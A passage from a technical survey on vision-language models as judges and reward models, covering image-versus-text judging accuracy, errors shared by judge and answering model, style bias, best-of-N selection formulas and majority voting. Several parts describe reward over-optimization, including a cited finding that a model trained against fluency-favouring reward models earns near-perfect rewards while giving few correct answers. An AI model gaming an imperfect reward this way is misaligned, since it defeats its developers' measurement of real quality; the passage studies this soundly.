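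Checking answers against an image can also make a verdict easier. If two answers differ only in the number of boats they say are tied to a jetty, a judge can choose between them by counting the boats correctly. Many visual questions have a clearer answer than the question of which of two poems is better, which no comparable fact can settle. On Multimodal RewardBench, the leading judges of 2024 did far better on short-answer visual questions than on general preferences.

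So the first claim is true only if the text verdict requires no evidence of its own. Even then, an extra step makes judging less accurate only if the judge often gets it wrong.

### The same information in text and in an image

The best test is to give a judge the same information both as an image and as text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues did this in their grid worlds, where GPT-5.4 judged many more pairs correctly from the simulator's record than from the pictures. However, the record listed exactly the facts that mattered, while a written description of a photograph would usually omit some of them.

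*VILBENCH* (Tu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of problem from MathVerse, a collection of mathematics problems with diagrams. In text-dominant problems, the wording supplies most of the information, while visual-dominant problems depend more on the diagram. GPT-4o wrote 24 solutions to each problem, and seven VLMs each picked the one they rated highest. The table compares the average accuracy of the selected solutions, in percent, with that of the single solution GPT-4o produced by always choosing the most probable next token.

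| Method | Text-dominant | Visual-dominant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's single solution | 58.9 | 51.0 |
| Selection by a score for the final output | 62.2 | 49.0 |
| Selection by scores for each step | 62.0 | 48.9 |

Selection raised scores by about 3 points on text-dominant problems and lowered them by about 2 on visual-dominant ones. Tu and colleagues conclude that current VLMs are better critics of text.

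The result fits the second claim, but poor judging is not the only possible cause. A judge that picked solutions at random would score the average accuracy of the 24 samples, which may be lower than the accuracy of GPT-4o's single solution. The table doesn't give this average, so the judges may have done better than random on the visual-dominant problems too. GPT-4o may also have misread a diagram in all 24 attempts, and then even a perfect judge would have no correct solution to pick. The two groups may differ in difficulty as well, since Tu and colleagues used a sample of MathVerse.

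Two other studies control the content more closely, although they test models that answer questions rather than judge answers. *TokenSwap* (2026) replaced concepts in written problems with pictures. One picture lowered accuracy by 13.5 percentage points, and more pictures lowered it by around 20. Every model lost accuracy, though reasoning models lost less than others, and changing the prompt didn't help. To check whether the longer input was responsible, the study restored the text and added blank white images of the same size, which changed accuracy by no more than a point.

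*Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) compared models' accuracy on ordinary text and on pictures of the same text. Models were less accurate on the pictures, mainly because they reasoned less when given a problem as an image, though the size of the loss varied with the task and the data. A small amount of training on written reasoning, paired with the images, raised accuracy on the pictures to the level of text or above. Part of the difference between images and text may therefore reflect how developers have trained their models so far. But a picture of printed text is an easy image, and this training may help less with counting objects in a photograph.

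A similar result holds for judges of speech. *MTalk-Bench* (2025) measured how well a judge's ratings of non-verbal sounds, such as laughter and background noise, matched human ratings. The correlation was close to zero when the judge was given the raw audio, but often exceeded 0.85 when the sounds were written into the transcript, for example as "[laughs]". The judge could evaluate these cues but couldn't extract them from the recording.

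Chen and colleagues tried something similar with images in MLLM-as-a-Judge, using about a tenth of their data. They either replaced each image with a detailed description or gave the judge neither the image nor a description. The table shows pairwise accuracy in percent, excluding ties.

| Judge | With description | Without description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 87.8 | 86.8 |
| Gemini | 78.5 | 75.8 |
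| GPT-3.5 | 59.1 | 64.4 |
| LLaMA2-70b | 55.0 | 53.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7b | 54.3 | 73.1 |

They concluded that descriptions greatly improve text judges, and that judges with descriptions can even outperform judges with images. The pairwise results do not support this. Mixtral lost 19 points with the description, and GPT-4V gained only one, which is within the noise for about 400 pairs. With the description, GPT-4V scored above the 77.3% it had reached with images on the full benchmark, but it also did so with neither image nor description, so the subset was probably easier. GPT-4V's scores for single answers are better evidence that descriptions help, because their correlation with human scores was 0.299 without a description and 0.435 with one.

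Checking a short answer is easy when the visual facts are written down. In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026), a judge received the correct reading of each image and decided whether a model's answer matched it. An author reviewed 719 verdicts and accepted 718, but could see the judge's verdict, which may have encouraged agreement. The study didn't test the same judge with only the image.

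*Judge Anything* (2025) reports evidence against the second claim. Judges' agreement with people barely changed with the type of input, but it was lower for video or audio outputs than for text or images. By that measure, an image in the question is not a serious obstacle. However, the benchmark used different tasks for each type of input, so easier image tasks could have hidden a difficulty with images. The grid-world test is stronger evidence because it changed only the form of the information.

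### Mistakes shared by the judge and the answering model

If a judge misreads the same images as the model whose answers it judges, its average accuracy at reading images overstates how many mistakes it will catch. Suppose both models misread 20% of images. If their mistakes are independent, the judge correctly reads 80% of the images that the other model misread. Now suppose the judge misreads 60% of those images and 10% of the rest. It still misreads $0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 20\%$ overall, but it can catch at most 40% of the other model's mistakes.

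A shared image encoder could lead the judge and the answering model to make the same mistakes. If it produces nearly the same vectors for an image of four boats and an image of five, both models receive the same poor information. A text judge doesn't have an equivalent problem because it receives the exact words that the answering model received.

VLMs from many developers score low on VL-RewardBench's filtered pairs, which is indirect evidence that they make the same mistakes. They might misread images in the same ways, but they might also share a preference for detailed answers, and the benchmark can't distinguish the two. A direct test would keep the judge's language model fixed and vary only whether its vision encoder matched the answering model's.

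Related models also share mistakes in text. Tan and colleagues made a second set of pairs from answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude scored 64.3% on the pairs made from GPT-4o's answers but 44.8% on the pairs made from its own. GPT-4o scored 56.6% on its own pairs and 53.9% on Claude's, so Claude's pairs were probably harder. Still, Claude beat GPT-4o by 7.7 points on GPT-4o's pairs and trailed it by 9.1 points on Claude's, which suggests that each model had particular trouble with its own answers.

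This is partly because judging a problem and solving it require similar knowledge. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the JudgeBench questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, while Claude solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly. The two rates differ much more within subjects. Claude solved 88.1% of the coding problems but judged only 64.3% of the coding pairs correctly.

Tu and colleagues found that GPT-4o was the strongest of the judges they tested at answering visual questions but did poorly at picking the best solutions. They suggest that it rates answers too generously. But GPT-4o also wrote the candidate solutions, so it may have done poorly partly because it repeated the same misreadings when judging them.

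Using an unrelated judge is an obvious way to reduce shared mistakes, but it may cause problems in training. Malik and colleagues found in text experiments that reinforcement learning could work much worse when the reward model and the model being trained came from different lineages. If the same is true of VLMs, developers will have to choose between a related judge that works better for training and an unrelated one that makes different visual mistakes.

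### Preferences that a judge can guess from the wording

A multimodal judge can score well without using the image if the better answer also reads better. Khanbayov and Kurban note that the visually correct answer in curated pairs is usually the more fluent one. Zou and colleagues measured an informativeness bias that shows how strongly judges respond to such cues.

Text reward models rely on style in much the same way. RM-Bench has three difficulty levels, according to *Reason Only When Needed* (2026). At the easy level, the correct answer is more detailed or more heavily formatted than the wrong one, and at the hard level, it is plainer. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists accuracies in percent for many models, including these five.

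| Text reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 92.4 | 75.2 | 45.5 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

The first two models score about 47 points lower on the hard level than on the easy level. GPT-4o's informativeness bias as a multimodal judge was a comparable 59 points, although the two tests divide their pairs differently. A strong preference for style over content is therefore not specific to images.

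The last model, which has 8 billion parameters and trained on 40 million preference pairs, loses only 4 points. Text models can evidently learn to resist style, at least the styles in this benchmark. Developers of multimodal models may find it harder to do the same because labelled pairs with images are more expensive.

Khanbayov and Kurban also cite a finding that text process reward models behave as "fluency detectors", so that a model trained against them can receive nearly perfect rewards while giving few correct answers.

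The fourth claim is therefore true. It explains why benchmark scores can overstate how much a judge uses the evidence, in both text and multimodal tasks, but it doesn't show that multimodal judging is harder. If anything, judging is easier when the preferred answer can be guessed from its wording, except on pairs where the more polished answer is wrong.

### What "harder" means

"Harder" could mean that judges are less accurate with images than with text on otherwise equally difficult problems. The grid-world experiment shows this for one judge, and *TokenSwap* shows a similar loss for models that answer questions. The same is likely true for ordinary photographs and long answers, but this has not been shown. A suitable test would have people write out all the relevant visual facts for a set of response pairs, then give each judge the image in one run and the written facts in the other.

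Judging multimodal outputs could also be harder in the sense that model judges fall further short of people. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, even the best judge scored well below the rate of agreement among human annotators, whereas in Zheng and colleagues' text study, GPT-4 agreed with people as often as people agreed with each other. But the benchmark's filtering of pairs raised the human agreement rate and probably lowered the judges' scores.

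The gap between models and people also depends on what makes a pair difficult. Tan and colleagues chose questions that they considered too hard for crowdworkers to judge reliably, so a strong model might beat ordinary annotators on JudgeBench. Many of the visual problems that models fail, such as following a rope through a tangle, are easy for people. A larger gap is therefore plausible for visual details, but nobody has established it for multimodal judging in general. Doing so would require the same annotators and the same selection rule for text and multimodal pairs.

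The remaining sense of "harder", that a multimodal judge has more ways to fail, has the best support. Like a text judge, it can prefer style to substance, share the answering model's mistakes or ignore its evidence. It can also lose a detail in the encoder, miscount objects it can detect individually, or misread a word on a sign as a more likely one. A text judge that receives the relevant facts in writing avoids these errors. How much they lower accuracy depends on the pair of answers being compared. They matter little if one answer contradicts itself, but they can decide the verdict when two equally fluent answers differ only in the number of boats they report.

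## What an unreliable judge can add in best-of-N selection

In best-of-N selection, where a judge keeps one of N drafts, even an unreliable judge can be useful. With two drafts, a judge that picks the right answer over a wrong one only slightly more often than chance makes the kept answer more likely to be right than a single draft. With more drafts, a judge with the same pairwise accuracy can help much more or even do harm, depending on how often the model is right, how many drafts there are and what kind of mistakes the judge makes.

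### Two drafts

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$ and drafts two answers independently. If both are right or both are wrong, the judge's choice makes no difference. The pair is mixed with probability $2p(1-p)$, and the judge then picks the right answer with probability $a$. The kept answer is therefore right with probability

$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)\,a = p + p(1-p)(2a-1).$$

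The last term is the gain over a single draft. For a model that is right 36% of the time, a judge with 55% accuracy on mixed pairs adds 2.3 percentage points, and a judge with 65% accuracy adds 6.9. A perfect judge adds 23.0. A judge with 45% accuracy subtracts 2.3, so a developer would do better to pick at random.

The gain also depends on $p(1-p)$, which is largest when the model is right half the time. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the 65% judge adds only 1.4 points, because the two drafts rarely differ in correctness.

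### Many drafts and a judge that accepts or rejects

With more than two drafts, pairwise accuracy no longer determines the result. Suppose the judge looks at each draft alone, accepting right answers with probability $t$ and wrong ones with probability $f$. A program then returns one of the accepted drafts at random, or any draft at random if the judge accepts none. Let $s = pt + (1-p)f$ be the probability that the judge accepts a given draft. The returned answer is right with probability

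$$P_N = \frac{pt}{s}\Big[1-(1-s)^N\Big] + p(1-t)(1-s)^{N-1}.$$

The first term covers the cases in which the judge accepts at least one draft, and the second covers the cases in which it rejects all of them and the random pick happens to be right. As $N$ grows, some draft almost always passes, and the result approaches

$$\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}.$$

This ceiling is the share of accepted drafts that are right. Drawing more samples can't raise it.

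The same judge also has a pairwise accuracy. On a mixed pair, it accepts only the right answer with probability $t(1-f)$. It treats the two answers alike with probability $tf + (1-t)(1-f)$, and a coin toss then settles the choice. Adding the first probability to half of the second gives

$$a = \frac{1+t-f}{2}.$$

Two judges with the same pairwise accuracy can differ greatly as selectors, because pairwise accuracy depends on the difference between $t$ and $f$, while the ceiling depends on their ratio. The table shows three judges with 65% pairwise accuracy, again for a model that is right 36% of the time. The strict judge accepts 30% of right answers and no wrong ones, the balanced judge accepts 65% of right answers and 35% of wrong ones, and the lenient judge accepts every right answer and 70% of wrong ones.

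| Drafts | Strict judge | Balanced judge | Lenient judge | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| 2 | 42.9% | 42.9% | 42.9% | 59.0% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 48.7% | 44.5% | 83.2% |
| 8 | 71.2% | 50.9% | 44.6% | 97.2% |
| 16 | 88.5% | 51.1% | 44.6% | 99.9% |
| Ceiling | 100% | 51.1% | 44.6% | 100% |

With two drafts, the three judges are equally useful, as follows from the pairwise formula. With eight, the strict judge yields about 71% and the lenient one about 45%. The strict judge often rejects right answers, but this does little harm when other drafts are also right. With the lenient judge, drafts after the fourth add almost nothing, because by then it has nearly always accepted at least one answer, and more than half of the answers it accepts are wrong.

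Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves a formula of this kind for any verifier (any procedure that checks candidate answers, from software tests to language-model judges). In that version, the system returns nothing if the verifier rejects every draft, which counts as a failure. The strict judge would then reach only 59.9% with eight drafts, so about 11 points of its 71.2% come from the random fallback. Both rules have the same ceiling. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) uses a different method to reach a similar conclusion, that increasing the number of samples shrinks the error due to limited sampling to zero but does not remove the error due to the verifier.

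### Variation in difficulty and shared errors

These calculations make three assumptions that don't hold exactly: every question is equally hard, the drafts are independent, and the judge's verdicts on different drafts are independent given which drafts are right.

If questions differ in difficulty, mixed pairs are rarer than the average accuracy suggests. Averaged over questions,

$$\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)] = \bar p(1-\bar p) - \mathrm{Var}(p),$$

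where $\bar p$ is the model's mean accuracy. Suppose a model always gets 20% of questions right, never gets another 40% right, and answers the remaining 40% correctly two times in five. Its mean accuracy is still 36%, but with two drafts the 65% judge now adds 2.9 points instead of 6.9. Even a perfect judge choosing among eight drafts would reach only 59%, compared with 97% when all questions are equally hard.

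Differences in problem difficulty greatly reduce the benefit of repeated tries in real data. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a text model, solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would contain a correct solution for 96% of the problems. The measured figure is only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

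Judges repeat their mistakes too. If the judge can't count the boats in a photograph, it will probably have trouble with every draft that gives a count. In an extreme case, the judge separates right from wrong perfectly on 30% of the questions and chooses at random on the other 70%. Its pairwise accuracy is $0.3 + 0.7/2$, or 65%. With eight drafts and equally hard questions, the judge picks a correct draft $0.3 \times 97.2\% + 0.7 \times 36\%$, or about 54%, of the time.

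A strict judge of this type accepts nothing on the difficult 70%, and a lenient one accepts everything. Both now reach 54%, because shared errors lower the strict judge's result from 71% and raise the lenient judge's from 45%. Strictness helps only when each right answer has a separate chance of being accepted, and extra drafts don't provide that if the picture itself is what makes judging difficult.

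The judge's mistakes are more harmful when the answering model shares them. If both misread an image in the same way, the judge will prefer the drafts that contain the misreading. In the worst case, the judge can tell right from wrong only for images that the answering model always reads correctly. Those images have no wrong drafts to reject, so selection adds nothing.

Asking the judge again may not help either. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. He also derives the condition under which voting lowers the ceiling. If $T_k$ and $F_k$ are the shares of right and wrong answers that a majority of $k$ calls accepts, $k$ calls are worse than one when

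$$\frac{F_k}{F_1} > \frac{T_k}{T_1}.$$

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. A majority vote of three independent judgments would accept 99.3% of right answers and 78.4% of wrong ones, a relative increase of 4.5% for right answers and 12% for wrong ones. For a model with 36% accuracy, the ceiling would fall from 43.3% to 41.6%. In Iyengar's data, real judges met the condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

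### How more drafts can make the result worse

In the accept-or-reject model, if the judge is better than chance, extra drafts eventually stop improving the result but don't make it worse. They can make it worse when the judge gives graded scores and the program keeps the highest-scoring draft. The result then depends on which answers get the very highest scores, and a judge that is accurate on average may be wrong about those answers.

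Suppose a judge scores answers as low, medium or high. It gives most right answers a medium score and most wrong answers a low one, but it gives a high score to a few wrong answers that contain detailed fabrications.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 20% | 78% | 2% |
| Wrong answers | 60% | 35% | 5% |

Its pairwise accuracy is 68%, higher than that of the three judges above. Among answers from a model that is right 36% of the time, 56% of those with a medium score are right, but only 18% of those with a high score. If the program breaks ties at random, the accuracy of the kept answer changes as follows.

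| Drafts | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 36.0% | 44.5% | 48.4% | 45.4% | 38.0% | 28.7% | 21.2% |

With four drafts, a high score is rare, and the program usually keeps a draft with a medium score. With 64, at least one draft nearly always gets a high score, and that draft is usually wrong. Accuracy eventually falls to 18%, half that of a single draft. Iyengar proves more generally that accuracy under this kind of selection approaches the share of right answers in the top score band.

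Researchers call this reward over-optimization. Khanbayov and Kurban cite work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton from 2023 for the principle that optimising an imperfect stand-in for a goal eventually harms the goal itself. Best-of-N selection is a fairly mild form of optimisation. Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, puts the selected answers at most

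$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

from the model's own distribution. That is 1.2 for 8 drafts and 3.9 for 128. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, so it can push a model much further toward answers that the judge overrates.

False acceptances also become more common among hard questions, even if the judge never changes. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives a formula for a verifier that accepts all right answers and a share $\epsilon$ of wrong ones. If the model is right with probability $\alpha$, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

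$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}.$$

With $\epsilon = 5\%$, about 5% of accepted answers are wrong when the model solves the question half the time, but 83% are wrong when it solves the question once in a hundred tries. An answer accepted only after many failures is therefore suspect. When human experts rechecked accepted answers for the study, they found that the share of false acceptances rose with the number of attempts the model had needed. Language-model judges underestimated this share.

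*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found the same pattern in programming, with software tests as the verifier. Each extra attempt could produce a correct program or a faulty one that passed the tests, and the share of faulty ones grew with the number of attempts. The paper concludes that a weak model can't match a strong one just by trying more often if faulty programs can pass the tests. When the harm from a wrong answer far outweighs the benefit of a right one, the best number of attempts can be zero.

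The false acceptance rate also depends on which model wrote the answers. On three sets of programming problems, Iyengar confirmed an earlier finding that verifiers accept wrong answers more often when they come from stronger models. A developer who measures $f$ on one model's mistakes can't assume that it is the same for another model.

### The best-of-8 test in VL-RewardBench

Li and colleagues tested whether scores on VL-RewardBench predict how useful a judge is. They had two small VLMs, Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, draft eight answers to each question in MMMU-Pro, and six judges compared the drafts in pairs to choose one. With GPT-4o as the judge, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy rose from 35.7% to 52.5%. Across the six judges, the correlation between accuracy on VL-RewardBench and improvement on MMMU-Pro was 0.946 for Qwen2-VL and 0.914 for LLaVA-OneVision.

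The formulas above allow a gain of 16.8 points even though the judge's macro average on the benchmark is only 62.4%. If every question were equally hard, a lenient judge that accepts all right answers would need a pairwise accuracy of about 75% to produce this gain with eight drafts. A balanced judge would need 67%, and a strict judge that accepts no wrong answers would need 56%. GPT-4o scored 70.5% on the benchmark's reasoning pairs, which resemble MMMU-Pro most closely.

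The two correlations are less informative than they look. With six judges, the approximate 95% confidence intervals are 0.58 to 0.99 for the first and 0.40 to 0.99 for the second. Both use the same judges, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Some of the benchmark's reasoning pairs also come from MMMU-Pro, so a judge with good subject knowledge will do well on both tests.

GPT-4o is much stronger than the models whose answers it was judging, so it may have solved each question itself and picked an answer that matched its own. In that case, a developer could have asked GPT-4o directly. The harder and more useful test is whether a judge can improve the answers of a model as capable as itself.

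The result also shows why a judge with a low score on VL-RewardBench can still help with selection. Most of the benchmark's pairs are ones that four small models had misjudged, while best-of-N selection uses whatever the answering model produces. Gemini 1.5 Flash was right on 54% of these filtered pairs and about 95% of random ones. In the two-draft formula with $p = 0.36$, these accuracies give gains of 1.8 and 20.7 points.

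Neither figure is a good estimate for real drafts, though. Some of the random pairs contain planted errors, and best-of-N drafts all come from one model, which Hu and colleagues found makes them harder to judge. The relevant accuracy is probably between the two, and a developer has to measure it on the actual drafts.

As on RewardBench 2, the number of candidates affects the scores. *You Only Judge Once* lists results for R1-Reward, a generative judge with 7 billion parameters. It scores 71.4% on VL-RewardBench and 82.2% on Multimodal RewardBench, which use pairs, but only 58.8% on an image benchmark and 44.9% on a video benchmark where it has to pick the best of four answers and guessing would give 25%. If the best answer has to win three independent comparisons, those last two scores correspond to pairwise accuracies of about 84% and 77%, so they don't show that the judge is worse at choosing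 among four.

### Results from ViLBench

The MathVerse results for text-dominant and visual-dominant problems come from a larger test that Tu and colleagues ran for ViLBench. GPT-4o also wrote solutions to questions from MMStar, MathVista, MMMU-Pro and RealWorldQA. The same seven judges (GPT-4o itself and six VLMs with 3 to 8 billion parameters) scored the solutions from 1 to 5. The baseline was again a single GPT-4o solution.

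Most judges beat the baseline on four of the five benchmarks once they had more than four solutions to choose from. On the fifth, RealWorldQA, which consists of questions about everyday photographs, only four of the seven judges beat the baseline with 16 solutions. This is consistent with the losses on MathVerse's visual-dominant problems.

The team also compared scoring each step with scoring only the end of a solution. Scoring only the end was better by an average of 0.3 points on four benchmarks, but scoring each step was better by 1.7 points on RealWorldQA. On MMStar and MathVista, averaging the last two steps beat scoring only the end by about half a point. These differences are small compared with the effect of the material.

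The correlation between a model's ability to answer questions and its ability to score steps was close to zero, though it was higher when the judges scored only the end of a solution. If GPT-4o picked poorly among its own solutions because it rated them too generously, as the team suggests, it was a lenient judge in the sense used above.

Tu and colleagues then selected 600 questions on which step scores had helped more than end scores. They used these to compare untrained VLMs with two process reward models, URSA from another team and their own ViLPRM, which has 3 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the answering models.

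| Judge | 2 drafts | 4 drafts | 8 drafts | 16 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30.7 | 31.5 | 29.7 | 28.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 30.7 | 31.2 | 29.7 | 29.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.0 | 30.8 | 29.0 | 26.7 |
| URSA | 31.0 | 30.8 | 30.0 | 30.3 |
| ViLPRM | 31.5 | 32.0 | 31.0 | 31.3 |

The average probably falls from four to eight drafts because the figures for 8 and 16 drafts leave out OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the four answering models, rather than because of over-optimization, which the pattern resembles. The team drew only four solutions from o1 because of the cost.

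The change from 8 to 16 drafts doesn't have this problem. All three untrained judges got worse, by 0.7 to 2.3 points, while the two trained ones improved by 0.3. With 600 questions, differences of less than a point could easily be noise. Theory predicts a decline for judges that give their highest scores to some wrong answers, but only the drop for Qwen2.5-VL-7B is large enough to take seriously.

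### VisualPRM and the value of training

In *VisualPRM*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter process reward model to select among candidate solutions. To label the training data automatically, they had a model continue each partial solution 16 times and counted a step as correct if at least one continuation reached the right final answer. The reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and a solution's score is the average of these probabilities.

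The tests covered seven benchmarks of visual mathematics, logic and academic knowledge, with eight drafts per question. Average accuracy rose for all six answering models, with gains ranging from 3.7 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 8.9 points for InternVL2.5-26B. The largest model, InternVL2.5-78B, gained 5.9 points.

For InternVL2.5-8B, Wang and colleagues compared other ways of choosing among the eight drafts. An outcome reward model scores each solution as a whole. The two values marked "about" were calculated from the gaps they report.

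| Way of choosing | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| A single answer | 32.8 |
| Random choice | 33.0 |
| InternVL2.5-8B as judge | 33.2 |
| InternVL2.5-78B as judge | 34.2 |
| Majority vote | about 38.7 |
| Outcome reward model | about 39.6 |
| VisualPRM | 41.1 |

The untrained judges added almost nothing, even though the larger one had nearly ten times as many parameters as the model it was judging. They gave similar scores to most solutions, so picking the highest-scoring one was almost like picking at random. On a separate set of solutions with human labels for each step, InternVL2.5-8B had an F1 score of 76.8 for correct steps but only 19.2 for incorrect ones, because it rarely called a step wrong.

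Selecting answers with VisualPRM gained 8.3 points over taking a single answer, but a majority vote, which needs no judge, would have gained about 5.9 of those points. The judge itself therefore added about 2.4 points.

With 128 drafts, VisualPRM's lead grew to 3.1 points over majority voting and 4.3 over the outcome reward model. The outcome model had been slightly ahead of majority voting with eight drafts but was now about a point behind. It also did worse with 128 drafts than with 64. The drop is consistent with over-optimization, but Wang and colleagues saw it only for InternVL2.5-8B, and a small drop could be random variation. VisualPRM kept improving, possibly because a wrong solution has to look convincing at every step to get a high average score.

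*VRPRM* (2025) reports much larger gains than VisualPRM for a process reward model that reasons in writing before it scores. Choosing among eight drafts raised accuracy on six multimodal benchmarks by 21.8 to 23.4 points for answering models of three sizes. The two papers used different mixes of benchmarks and answering models, so the figures don't show that written reasoning caused the difference. A gain this large is possible only if the drafts often contained a right answer that the model would usually have missed on a single try.

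### Comparison with majority voting and the best available draft

A judge's gain over a single answer doesn't show whether the judge was worth its cost. For that, a study also needs the result of majority voting, which researchers call self-consistency, and the result of an oracle that always finds a right draft if there is one. *Investigating Inference-time Scaling for Chain of Multi-modal Thought* (2025) defines the majority answer as

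$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

the answer that the most drafts reach. It notes that best-of-N selection can be more efficient than voting when a strong verifier is available.

Majority voting works when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. Suppose a model reads an angle correctly in 36% of its drafts. If its mistakes are spread evenly over four other values, each wrong answer appears in 16% of drafts, and with enough drafts voting will pick the right one. If the model always makes the same mistake, that wrong answer appears in 64% of drafts, and voting over eight drafts with random tie-breaking lowers accuracy from 36% to about 22%. A judge can be most helpful in the second case, but only if it doesn't misread the angle in the same way.

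Majority voting also misses correct answers that appear in only a few drafts. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) showed that the share of text problems with at least one correct draft keeps rising with the number of drafts, while majority voting and selection by a reward model level off. On MATH, Iyengar reports that majority voting over Llama-3-8B-Instruct's drafts stayed near 43%, while an oracle that always picks a correct draft when one exists reached 98%, leaving most of the possible gain for a better selector.

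The share of the possible gain that a judge can capture varies widely. In one text experiment in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025), a single answer was right 50.3% of the time. With 16 drafts, majority voting reached 57.5%, a generative judge trained to assess whole solutions reached 70.0%, and the oracle reached 85.9%. The judge therefore captured 55% of the possible gain, and voting captured 20%. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) found the opposite on MATH, the AIME mathematics competition and GPQA, where majority voting consistently beat best-of-N selection.

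On image tasks, untrained judges have mostly done worse than majority voting. *Aha Moment Revisited* (2025) tested VLMs trained by reinforcement learning on geometry problems. Voting beat having the model check its own drafts and keep the best, whether there were four drafts or eight. This is the least favourable arrangement for a judge, because a model checking its own work will tend to repeat its misreadings. *DreamPRM-1.5* (2025) describes voting as a strong baseline on MMMU that often closes much of the gap between a single answer and the oracle. *VisConf* (2026) cites a recent finding that VLMs gain only modestly from extra samples when selection relies on voting or on the length and wording of answers.

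Majority voting works only for tasks with short answers that can match exactly. Two captions of the same photograph will rarely be identical, so for captions and other open-ended answers, a developer has to use a judge or some other scoring method.

### Whether other tests predict success in selection

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* includes one of the most thorough recent tests of selection. Qwen3-VL models with 2 and 8 billion parameters generated 16 answers to each of 2,500 prompts, including captioning, mathematics and academic questions. Several reward models chose among the answers, and the study compared them with controls ranging from random choice to the oracle.

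A reward model's rank on the standard benchmarks did not predict its rank in selection, so the strong correlation that Li and colleagues measured for generative judges doesn't seem to carry over to scalar models. In some cases, the study's own scalar model beat majority voting by 7 to 11 points, but so did a much simpler method that needed no training and scored each draft by the probability the underlying VLM assigned to it.

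In the clearest example, the researchers retrained the scalar model on errors that automatic checks had found in the answering model's drafts. The captions it selected then contained fewer hallucinations than the answering models' ordinary captions, by 5.1 points on the CHAIR measure, but its scores fell on every reward benchmark. Selection requires a judge to recognise the mistakes of the one model it is judging, whereas the benchmarks test mistakes by many models.

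The researchers trained another version to prefer human-written captions over captions the answering model wrote for the same images. The two kinds of caption differ in style and length as well as accuracy, so a model trained on them can learn the wrong preference. This version scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance, and in selection it consistently picked captions with more hallucinations.

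Khanbayov and Kurban examined whether tests of grounding are better predictors. In their GroundJudge audit, eight judges chose among several solutions to questions about charts from ChartQA. One solution was correct, one contained a logical mistake, and four gave a false value for a bar. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked a visually wrong solution least often, in 11% of cases, and Llama-3.2-Vision did so most often, in 71%. An appendix table gives 8% and 55% for the same two judges, although it counts every flawed solution and should therefore show higher rates. The exact rates are therefore uncertain.

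Neither grounding measure predicted these rates. The Verdict Grounding Score, which measures whether a verdict follows an edit to the image, had a rank correlation of 0.00 with the error rate on ChartQA. VisualPRM had the second-highest mean score in the audit but chose a flawed solution in 42% of cases. The detection rate, which measures how often a judge scores a correct solution above an altered one, had a correlation of +0.60 with the same error rate, so judges that detected more errors tended to choose flawed solutions more often. On ScienceQA, the correlation was −0.66. With only eight judges, neither result was statistically significant.

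Claude Sonnet 4.5 is largely responsible for the odd result on ChartQA. It had the lowest detection rate, 21%, and the lowest error rate in selection. If it scored the correct solution above the altered one in only 21% of cases but selected the correct one in nearly 90%, the two must often have tied, and the program must have broken most of those ties in favour of the correct solution. Random tie-breaking would probably have made its error rate much higher.

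The most direct way to find out what a judge adds is to test it on a sample of the answering model's own drafts. Iyengar proposes labelling 8 to 64 drafts for each trial question, using these to estimate the error rates of the model and the verifier, and then calculating the best number of drafts and verifier calls for a given budget. In tests on mathematics, science and programming, this method came within 0.8 points of the best possible plan, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. Those tasks did not involve images, which the judge and the answering model may also misread in the same way. Labelled drafts would reveal that problem too, because they show how often the judge accepts the answering model's mistakes.

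## Methods that make a judge check the image

Most of the proposed methods address response anchoring, in which a judge reads the image correctly but still accepts an answer's false description of it. Such a judge needs to be made to compare the description with the image, whereas a judge that misreads the image needs a better view of it. Some methods change only the prompt and work with any vision-language model, while others train a model specifically to judge.

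### Training on examples of judgments

LLaVA-Critic is LLaVA-OneVision trained further on 113,000 judging examples. Li and colleagues tested a pointwise and a pairwise version, each with 7 billion parameters, on VL-RewardBench. They treated the answer the pointwise critic scored higher as its choice. The pointwise critic reached 52.9% and the pairwise critic 47.4%, compared with 38.2% for the model without this further training. These figures cover only the pairs for which the team could extract a score from the pointwise critic's output.

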